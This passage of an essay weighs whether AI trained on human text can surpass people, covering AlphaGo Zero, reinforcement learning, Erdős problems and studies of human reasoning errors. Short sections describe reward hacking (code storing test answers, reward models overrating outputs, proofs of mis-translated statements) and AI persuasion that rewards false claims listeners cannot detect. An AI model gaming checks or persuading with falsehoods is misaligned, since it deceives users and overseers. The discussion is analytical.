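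In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people this way, but he cited research since the 1950s in which simple linear formulas made better clinical judgments than experts when there were few cues to weigh. The small model that learned to fit ellipses to simulated orbits is closer to his example, though its designers chose a set-up they expected to help. Better priors don't seem necessary to explain the chess result, since random blunders account for most of it.

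Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without being able to state it, such as a judge's ability to recognise a clearer letter than she could have written. A model that has learned to predict people's judgments can search for text that they would rate highly. In one study Cunningham discusses, a model learned from people's judgments of summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham doubts that the comparison was fair, because the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' criteria.

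Cunningham accepts that training on ratings is not purely imitative, so the summaries cannot show what imitation achieves by itself. They do show that human data can contain more than the people who wrote it can produce on request. This weakens the argument that what those people wrote sets a ceiling on a model's performance.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Whether a model has beaten people also depends on which people we compare it with. Cunningham separates four standards, each of which requires the model's average squared error to be no higher than a different human figure:

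- Weak: the average of the individual people's errors.
- Medium: the error of the group's average answer.
- Strong: the error of the best single person over all the questions.
- Super-strong: the error of whichever person is best on each question.

The weak standard is the easiest to meet, and the super-strong standard is at least as hard as the strong one. The medium standard can be easier or harder than the strong and super-strong standards. If a jar holds 100 beans and two people guess 90 and 110, the group's average answer is exactly right and beats both guesses. If they guess 100 and 140, the average is 120, which is worse than the first person's guess.

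Cunningham argues that reducing noise and combining expertise can meet every standard except the super-strong one (beating every person on the same question), which requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. This isn't quite right for numerical estimates. If two people guess 90 and 110 and the true value is 100, the average beats both of them. In a large crowd, though, someone will usually land closer than the average by luck.

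By these standards, the chess models with caps of 1000 and 1300 were strongly superhuman relative to the players in their data, but they were far weaker than the best human players. Stockfish's level 1 has a rating of about 1550, slightly above either model. There is also no evidence that they met the super-strong standard, even relative to the players in their data. At the lowest temperature, the model with the 1000 cap chose Stockfish's top move only about 30% of the time, and in many positions some player in the data would have found a better move than the model did.

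GPT-2 also met the strong standard in the denoising test, scoring over 80% when each expert knew 20% of the facts. It did not meet the super-strong standard. With 100 experts, at least one almost certainly knew any given fact, so an imaginary person who could always consult the right expert would have scored close to 100%. The result of the selection test was much closer to that score, but a model that takes each answer from someone who knows it can at best match it.

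Only the two-step test went past the super-strong standard, because none of its experts had the facts to work out the answer. The model still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong unless it wrote out the intermediate step. A company that calls its system superhuman could mean any of the four standards, and an imitator can meet the first three using only knowledge that someone else already had.

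### Whether recombining is discovering

The answers in the two-step test were new to every expert, but they followed from facts the experts had already written down. A defender of the ceiling claim can reply that rearranging what people know is not discovery. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that their result offers no evidence that a model could produce a novel solution that a human expert could not devise, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery".

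I would not distinguish too sharply between combining existing knowledge and discovering something new, since a scientist who connects two published findings for the first time has discovered something. But some discoveries require rejecting what most people have written, and voting is badly suited to those.

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that AI is backward-looking and imitative, whereas people form theories about what could be true and then act on them. They imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633. Its answers would describe Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun as delusional, because Aristotle, Ptolemy and centuries of textbooks would outweigh a few heretics in its training data. Its answers would be more likely to support Tycho Brahe's astrology. Felin and Holweg think a model gives a true answer only because people happened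 to say it more often.

This is the earlier case in which half the writers share a wrong answer, and Felin and Holweg are right that a vote would go against Galileo. Selecting the recognised experts might not help, since most of them disagreed with him. But a model can also learn from what people observed, not only from what they believed. Cunningham's two prompts about Venus show the difference. The model of 1633 might answer that the Earth doesn't move and still predict the planets better than the textbooks did, if it had found the right pattern in the astronomical records. Someone would then have to notice that its predictions conflicted with its answer.

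Felin and Holweg also argue that people hold beliefs the existing data do not support, then create new data. The Wright brothers broke flight down into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which experiments to run. I think this is a better argument than the one about Galileo. A model that only predicts text cannot build a wind tunnel, however good its priors are. But that limits its ability to test ideas, and doesn't show that it could never come up with one.

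Some of Felin and Holweg's evidence is out of date. They cited a set of abstract puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet as a test of whether AI could solve problems it had not memorised, which they thought the models of the time could not do. Later models have done far better on the first version of that test. Because modern models learn from much more than imitation, this improvement is evidence against a general claim about the limits of AI, but it is little evidence about what copying human text can achieve. Felin and Holweg allowed that future systems might reproduce the kinds of reasoning they considered uniquely human.

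A model trained on past data can still make good forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), compared how well language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs predicted which of 30 ongoing technology fundraisers on Kickstarter would raise more money. All the fundraisers had launched after the models' training data ended. The human forecasters' rankings correlated with the final order at between 0.04 and 0.45, while the best model's correlated at 0.74. That model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

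Thirty projects is a small sample, and the researchers could identify the best model only after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates its score. But several other models scored above 0.60, so luck in picking the winner can't explain the whole gap. Felin and Holweg could fairly reply that predicting which pitch backers will like is different from thinking of the product. The people in the study also didn't write the training data, so this is evidence about forecasting rather than a test of transcendence.

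*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) continues the argument. Felin suggests testing the 1633 example with "time-locked" models, which learn only from text written before a certain date. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built such models, called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. If a time-locked model reached a discovery made after its cutoff, that would be strong evidence against Felin's position. A failure would be much weaker evidence for it, because almost everyone alive in 1912 would also have failed.

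In the same debate, Csaszar replies that people also learn only from past experience. This is true, but it doesn't answer the point about experiments, since people can choose what to experience next. More usefully, he suggests that AI could produce something new by searching huge numbers of possibilities, having several AI agents challenge each other's assumptions, or combining language models with other models that reason and predict. He adds that a system needs a clear signal of success to improve, such as a win or loss in chess. These methods are good reasons to doubt that AI in general can draw only on the past, but each goes beyond imitating human text.

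## Training on results instead of human examples

Reinforcement learning can supply the clear signal of success that Csaszar asks for. A model attempts a problem several times and developers reinforce the attempts that score well, so nobody has to show the model a good answer first.

### From matching answers to scoring them

Turing's sum shows how training on results changes the target. Suppose 60% of writers in a collection of texts give the wrong answer, 105621, and 30% give the right one, 105721. A model that predicts these texts well will give that wrong answer twice as often as the right one, and lowering the sampling temperature will increase that ratio.

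Now suppose the developers ask the model for ten attempts and three are right. A checker gives those three a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, so the average is 0.3. One common method then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely, with larger changes for scores further from the average. Over many rounds, the model learns to answer 105721 almost every time, even though most of the writers got the sum wrong.

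The score applies to the whole attempt, including any working the model writes before its answer, so training may reinforce a faulty method that happens to reach the right answer. If every attempt fails, all the scores are 0 and there is nothing to reinforce.

A person can read the attempts and score them. People can rate almost anything, including a letter of condolence, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores people would give. The reward model can score millions of outputs, but it picks up the raters' mistakes and adds some of its own. Training can then push the language model towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

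An automatic check can score a result without a person judging it. A program can determine who won a game, run code on sample inputs (a unit test) or confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language. But passing doesn't always guarantee much. If a unit test tries a sorting program on only three lists, a program that just stores those three answers will pass. A proof checker doesn't have this gap, but someone still has to write down the right statement to prove.

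### Go with and without human games

The best-known comparison between training on human examples and training on results comes from the board game Go. The AI company DeepMind built a program called AlphaGo, first training a neural network to predict expert human players' moves and then improving it with reinforcement learning. The company trained a second network to predict who would win, and combined the two with a search through possible continuations. In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

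*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games. It began by playing random moves against itself. At each turn it ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which took about 0.4 seconds and usually led to a much stronger move than its neural network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to match the results of this search more closely and predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle continued for 4.9 million games over about three days.

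For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network on human games. It matched professionals' moves more often than the self-taught network but was the weaker player. On positions from professional games, its top choice was the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. Within 24 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the player built on the human-trained network. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

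AlphaGo Zero's play still resembled human play in some ways as it grew stronger. A larger network that trained by self-play for 40 days matched the professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smaller one. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences from professional play before favoring variations that nobody had known. But it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn near the start, surprisingly late.

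AlphaGo is the closer parallel to a language model, because it learned first from people and then from results. Starting with human games did not limit it to human level. AlphaGo Master, a later version that also began with human games, won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. That match can't show whether the human games made Master weaker, because Master also used hand-made features that AlphaGo Zero did without.

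*If Anyone Builds It* cites the two programs as evidence that a model's design and computing power limit it more than human data does. That seems right for Go, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to two more board games. But all three games have advantages that most tasks lack. The developers gave AlphaGo Zero the complete rules, so it could simulate any line of play and score the final position with certainty.

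Search also accounted for much of its strength. The program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the network's first choice, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A language model that gives medical advice has no comparable way to try out a treatment a thousand times before recommending it.

### What raters can and cannot see

When output can't be checked automatically, training on human ratings can still make a model write better than people do, as the summaries Cunningham discusses suggest. Developers can train the model to write more of the kind of summary raters prefer, collect new comparisons from the improved model, and repeat. The model may eventually write summaries that none of the raters could have written, as long as they can still tell which of two is better.

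Reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this method runs into "an impenetrable ceiling" because a model cannot discover a better strategy if the raters fail to appreciate it. Silver was also the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper. A professional asked to rate AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences might well have marked them down. Silver and Sutton distinguish such ratings from feedback on consequences, which can also come from people. An expert who reads a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will turn out, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty.

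Raters can also reward errors they do not notice, and research on persuasion suggests how serious this could be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points. AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

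The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and cut its messages to human length, it only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

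Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect.

The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. Training a model on these listeners' ratings would therefore do little to make it accurate, and might teach it to make more claims.

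This doesn't show that training on ratings produced the AI's advantage, because Hackenburg and colleagues used existing models from several companies and instructed them to persuade by providing information. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper by Hackenburg and others, did test training aimed at persuasion. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much people's beliefs would change at each turn, and found that persuasion training could make chatbots substantially more persuasive.

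A change in belief is an actual consequence, like the taste of the cake, so a score based on it provides the feedback from the world that Silver and Sutton call for. But that score doesn't favor true claims over false ones that change minds equally well. The right consequence to measure is whether a political argument left the listener better informed, and nobody has a simple automatic test for that.

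### New ability or better odds

Automatic checks avoid the raters' blind spots, but researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

One way to investigate this is to measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one.

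Training has raised the average success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 45%. But with 100 attempts, the earlier model is almost certain to solve the easy problem and has an 87% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of about 93%. The trained model averages no more than 50%. Training has made the model more reliable but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern across several model families and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when *k* was small, and the base models did better when *k* was large. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits the trained model's reasoning ability. Distillation, in which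 a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Some of the base models' success over many attempts may have been luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 94% chance of getting the right answer at least once in ten tries. Luck matters less on tests that are hard to pass by accident, such as writing a long program that has to work on many inputs.

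It is also unclear what it means for a model to have a solution "already". AlphaGo Zero began by choosing moves at random, which gave it some chance of playing brilliantly. But with about 200 legal moves at each turn, its chance of playing a particular sequence of 50 moves was about 1 in 10¹¹⁵. Self-play made strong sequences routine, and it would be odd to describe this as merely making existing solutions more frequent. The finding about language models is informative because their base versions reached the solutions within a number of attempts that researchers could run.

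The result may also depend on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when training uses a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. A curriculum could plausibly help because a model that always fails a hard problem gets no useful signal from it. If the model first learns to solve easier problems that use the same steps, it may occasionally solve the hard one, and training can then build on those successes.

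Reliability matters more when the user can't recognise a correct answer. A hundred diagnoses are of little use to a patient who can't tell which one is right, so a model that gives the right one first is far better in practice. In formal mathematics, a computer can pick out the valid proof from a hundred attempts, so unreliability mainly adds to the computing bill.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about every current method, the limit they describe is the base model's ability. That would restrict trained models to human ability only if base models could not produce anything beyond it, however many attempts they had.

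### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems are a demanding test because the training data cannot contain their answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open problems because he considered them significant and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

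Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which do not count towards its score. Of the five problems it solved, it solved two every time it tried them and another two only once in three attempts, so a model can fail in a single attempt at a problem it is able to solve. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

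Two out of 68 is a low score, but people had solved none of the problems when the test began. On the two it solved, GPT-6 Astra did better than every person who had worked on them, which meets even the standard that Cunningham calls super-strong. The test also requires writing the proof in Lean, which can take far more work than the ordinary proof. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier AI-generated result with an ordinary proof of 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the Lean library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on.

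On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger set of claims in 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These figures do not give a success rate because one family can include several results or alternative proofs. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

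The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Checking is still far from complete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a Retraction Watch report in which an OpenAI representative said that about half the results had appeared without full verification.

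Some of the results bear on Bloom's list. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, and credited OpenAI's release with many of them. The September score of 2 out of 68 therefore shows what the five models could do on a small budget, but is weaker evidence of what AI could do by the end of October.

A correct proof may still be less original than it looks. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had found the solutions in existing papers, and that Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new,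 more substantial results on long-standing problems, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting drew on ideas from recent human papers without citing them properly.

Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, so borrowed ideas do not make a theorem less new, but they make it harder to tell how much the model contributed. These results also do not isolate the effect of training on checked answers, because GPT-6 Astra could consult an offline library of mathematics papers and work for hours on a problem, and nobody has reported how its base version would do with the same help. The results do show that a system that learned from human text can go on to prove things that no person had proved. A defender of the ceiling claim can still say that imitation alone would not have been enough.

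### Human data as the limit

Silver and Sutton would agree with that defender about imitation. They write that copying people can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human knowledge. They also think developers will soon have used most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They conclude that AI should learn mainly from experience, meaning data it generates by acting and observing what happens.

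"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians over many years, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. Its training data could therefore grow as it improved, unlike a fixed collection of human proofs.

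Silver and Sutton also imagine a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Felin and Holweg think their similar example, a model of 1633, shows what people can do and AI cannot. But Silver and Sutton think an AI able to run experiments and observe the results could overturn the beliefs it started with, as people did.

The argument is strongest where feedback is quick and hard to fake. Silver and Sutton list many other signals a model could learn from, including exam results, profits, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels. Some are slow, and many can improve for the wrong reasons. A tutoring system rewarded for exam results might drill pupils on likely questions and teach them little else. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which signals count, so that the system can correct a badly chosen goal.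 This would make human judgement part of the reward again, but require far less human data than imitation.

### What people still supply

Training on results doesn't give a system human examples to copy, but people still shape the training in other ways. A language model usually begins this training after it has learned from human text, and without that start it might never solve a hard problem even once. Even for AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, developers supplied the rules, a scoring system and a network designed to fit the grid of the board.

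People also choose the problems. Erdős and other mathematicians found Bloom's 68 problems interesting long before any model tried them. A proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is important, and it doesn't reward a clear explanation. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

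People often do the checking too. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish whether the proofs were correct without expert review. Lean can check each step, but only after someone has translated the problem into a formal statement. If the translation is inaccurate, a model can get full marks for proving the wrong statement. For this reason, Bloom checked every statement on his list that an AI had translated for the benchmark to make sure it still expressed the original problem.

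## How reliable people are at solving problems

The people who check a model's work make mistakes too. Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how often people get problems wrong, mostly with short puzzles that have a known answer. Wason's four-card problem, the Linda problem and a question about a medical test became central to a long dispute over whether people are rational.

### Four cards

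Peter Wason, a British psychologist, introduced his selection task in 1966. In its best-known version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Most people choose A alone or A and 4. Language Log's *The Wason selection test* reports that over thousands of replications, fewer than a quarter of people consistently solved abstract versions, even among Ivy League undergraduates. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil, only 9% of 32 students working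 alone got it right.

People do much better when the rule is familiar. Suppose each card stands for a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 19. Most people see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 19-year-old's drink, although the logical form is the same. When Richard Griggs and James Cox gave 40 students a similar problem in 1982, nearly three-quarters solved it, while none solved a version with letters and numbers.

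Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* explains the improvement by general rules that people have learned about permission, such as the rule that someone who does not meet the condition for an action must not take it. Following these rules happens to lead people to the right cards. However, people solving the bar problem are meant to assume the age limit and find who is breaking it, whereas Wason asked people whether the rule was true. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the question being easier.

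### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option.

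This breaks a basic law of probability, *P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(A). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda, and adding feminism improves the fit.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate each statement's probability separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. The rate fell to 57% when the other statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and to 56% when students chose which statement to bet on. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error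 on the rating version. Wording and training affect how often people make the error, but many still make it.

Later work also suggests that 85% is towards the high end. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found a lower rate when they offered a small payment for the right answer, and the rate fell further when people could discuss the problem in pairs or threes.

Doctors made the same mistake in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank patients' possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors rated a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had read the rare symptom, 60 confirmed that they had not assumed it was the patient's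 only one.

### One positive test

A harder problem concerns a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance they have the disease?

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues put this question to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. The right answer is about 2%. Only 18% of respondents gave it, while 45% answered 95%. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the exercise at one hospital with the same wording (*Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, 2014). Their 61 participants included 24 senior doctors, 26 junior doctors and 10 medical students (Health Imaging). Fourteen participants (23%) were right, and the most common answer was again 95% (*Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, Science News).

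Out of 1,000 people tested, one is ill, and that person tests positive if the test misses no one. About 50 of the 999 healthy people (5%) also test positive. So only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive is ill, a chance of just under 2%.

The general formula, Bayes' theorem, gives the same result:

*P*(ill | positive) = *P*(positive | ill) × *P*(ill) / *P*(positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0196

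People who answer 95% seem to confuse the chance that a healthy person tests negative, which is 95%, with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. They also ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

The question omits how many ill people the test misses, so the doctors had to assume a figure. This does not excuse their answer, because if the test missed some ill people, the chance that the patient is ill would be lower than 2%. A doctor might reasonably doubt that the patient is a random member of the public, since doctors usually test people for a reason. But 95% would be correct only if nearly half of the people tested were ill.

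### What the errors show

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could prove people irrational. He held that we find the rules of good reasoning by consulting people's intuitions about particular inferences and making those intuitions consistent. Psychologists must idealise the same intuitions to describe people's competence, meaning what they are able to do, so their description must agree with the rules. In his view, an experiment can therefore reveal only faulty performance, such as a slip, an illusion or a lack of mathematical training. If an apparent error has no such explanation, the experimenter has applied the wrong rule.

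Cohen thought this last mistake was common in base-rate problems. Suppose you have one of two fatal diseases, A or B, and can take the treatment for only one. Disease A is 19 times as common as B. A test that is right 80% of the time indicates B. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that you have B is only 4 in 23, but Cohen thought you should still take the treatment for B. In his view, the base rate matters to a hospital that wants a high overall success rate, but not to a patient who cares only about their own case.

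Cohen's advice seems wrong. Out of 100 patients like you, 95 have A and five have B. The test correctly reports B for four of those with B and wrongly reports it for 19 of those with A. So 23 patients get the same result as you, and if they all follow Cohen's advice, 19 will take the wrong treatment. You could ignore these numbers only if you knew something that set you apart from the other patients.

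Intuitions that survive reflection are a problem for Cohen's more general argument. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students the correct argument about Linda next to an argument for the opposite answer, that she resembles an active feminist more than a bank teller. The resemblance argument convinced 65% of them. If intuitions determine what counts as good reasoning, it is hard to see why these should not count. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 physicians their own conjunction errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. These doctors apparently accepted the rule but had failed to apply it, so they were wrong by their own standard as well as the experimenters'.

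The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a different, testable objection. He argues that people learned to reason about chance by counting events, and do badly when researchers give them percentages instead. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes *natural frequencies* as counts that give both the part and the whole, such as "10 out of 100". For Linda, the question becomes how many out of 100 women like her are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. Klaus Fiedler found in 1988 that 70–80% of people committed the fallacy when asked about probabilities, but 20–30% did when asked for numbers of people.

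A standard problem about breast cancer can be stated in percentages or in natural frequencies. In percentages, 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. In natural frequencies, 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer and eight of them test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 8%. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports that medical students got 6% of such problems right with percentages and 42% with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students' success rate rose with natural frequencies from 1% to 59% on one task and from an average of 7% to 45% over four tasks.

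The average gain across studies is smaller. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) discusses a meta-analysis in which the success rate was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who failed with natural frequencies had converted them back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation.

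Natural frequencies also make the problem easier because some of the multiplication is already done. The higher scores show that people can use a base rate when they can see how it affects the calculation, but not that a doctor who receives a percentage, as doctors often do, will convert it to a natural frequency.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West addressed the dispute by asking who makes the errors. If errors were random slips, people who got one problem wrong would be no more likely than others to get the next one wrong. If the experimenters had chosen the wrong rules, more able people would have little reason to follow those rules more often. Stanovich and West found that people who made errors on one task tended to make them on others, and that people with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually gave the standard answers more often. In one sample, 121 of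 150 students committed the Linda fallacy, and they averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than those who avoided it.

This pattern had exceptions. Students who gave the standard answer to a medical base-rate problem did not have higher SAT scores, so the result does not support the textbook rule for that problem. Doing well on the SAT may also involve guessing what an examiner wants. Still, random slips and badly chosen rules do not seem to explain all the errors, and some people reason better than others even when nobody has misread the question.

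This dispute matters less for using people as a benchmark than it may seem, because a human baseline measures performance. A doctor who could work out the right answer but tells the patient 95% has still given a wrong answer. Competence matters more for the ceiling claim, which is about the best a model could achieve, and Gigerenzer's results show that a low score can greatly understate what people can do.

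### Experts at work

Doctors can misjudge probabilities in their own work, though puzzles might exaggerate how often people go wrong in jobs where they know the material and have had years of practice. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who read several patient descriptions and estimated how likely each patient was to have a disease. Before any test, their median estimate was 10% for breast cancer and 5% for cervical cancer, while the evidence put the probabilities at 0.2% and 0.01%. The limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios* reports a similar finding among 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants in the United States.

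These are only written cases, and a doctor who overestimates a probability may still order the right test. But the same errors could affect treatment. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* gives the example of a difficult birth, where several things have to go well for a vaginal delivery to succeed. A doctor who commits the conjunction fallacy will overestimate the chance that they all do, and might delay a caesarean that the mother or baby urgently needs.

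Experts also disagree with one another. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use that word for unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. At one insurance company they describe, several underwriters each set a premium for the same customers. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average, but the typical difference was 55%, as when one asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700. The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges read the same 16 invented cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three. In one case, the average prison term was 1.1 years and the longest was 15.

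When two experts give different figures for the same case, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right figure. If underwriters' errors are independent and equally large on average, averaging nine of their premiums for the same case cuts the typical error to a third of one underwriter's. But as with the writers behind a model's data, combining judgements reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. A vote among the people in the 2014 medical study would have returned 95%, their most common answer, which was wrong.

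Fingerprint examiners' error rates are unusually well measured. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, and knew which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made this mistake at least once. About seven months later, 72 of them re-examined some of the same pairs and changed roughly one in ten of their definite decisions.

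The examiners knew they were being studied, so their error rates in ordinary casework could be higher or lower. Even so, 0.1% is far below the error rates on Wason's cards. Examiners train for years on one kind of problem, and their profession treats a false match as much worse than a missed one. How reliable people are depends heavily on which people and which task we choose.

### Why people achieve more than they score alone

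Most of Moshman and Geil's students failed the selection task when they worked alone. When 20 groups of five or six students discussed the task, 75% of the groups chose the right cards. Most people start with the wrong answer, so the groups could not have done this by majority vote, and a student who has the right answer has to persuade the others.

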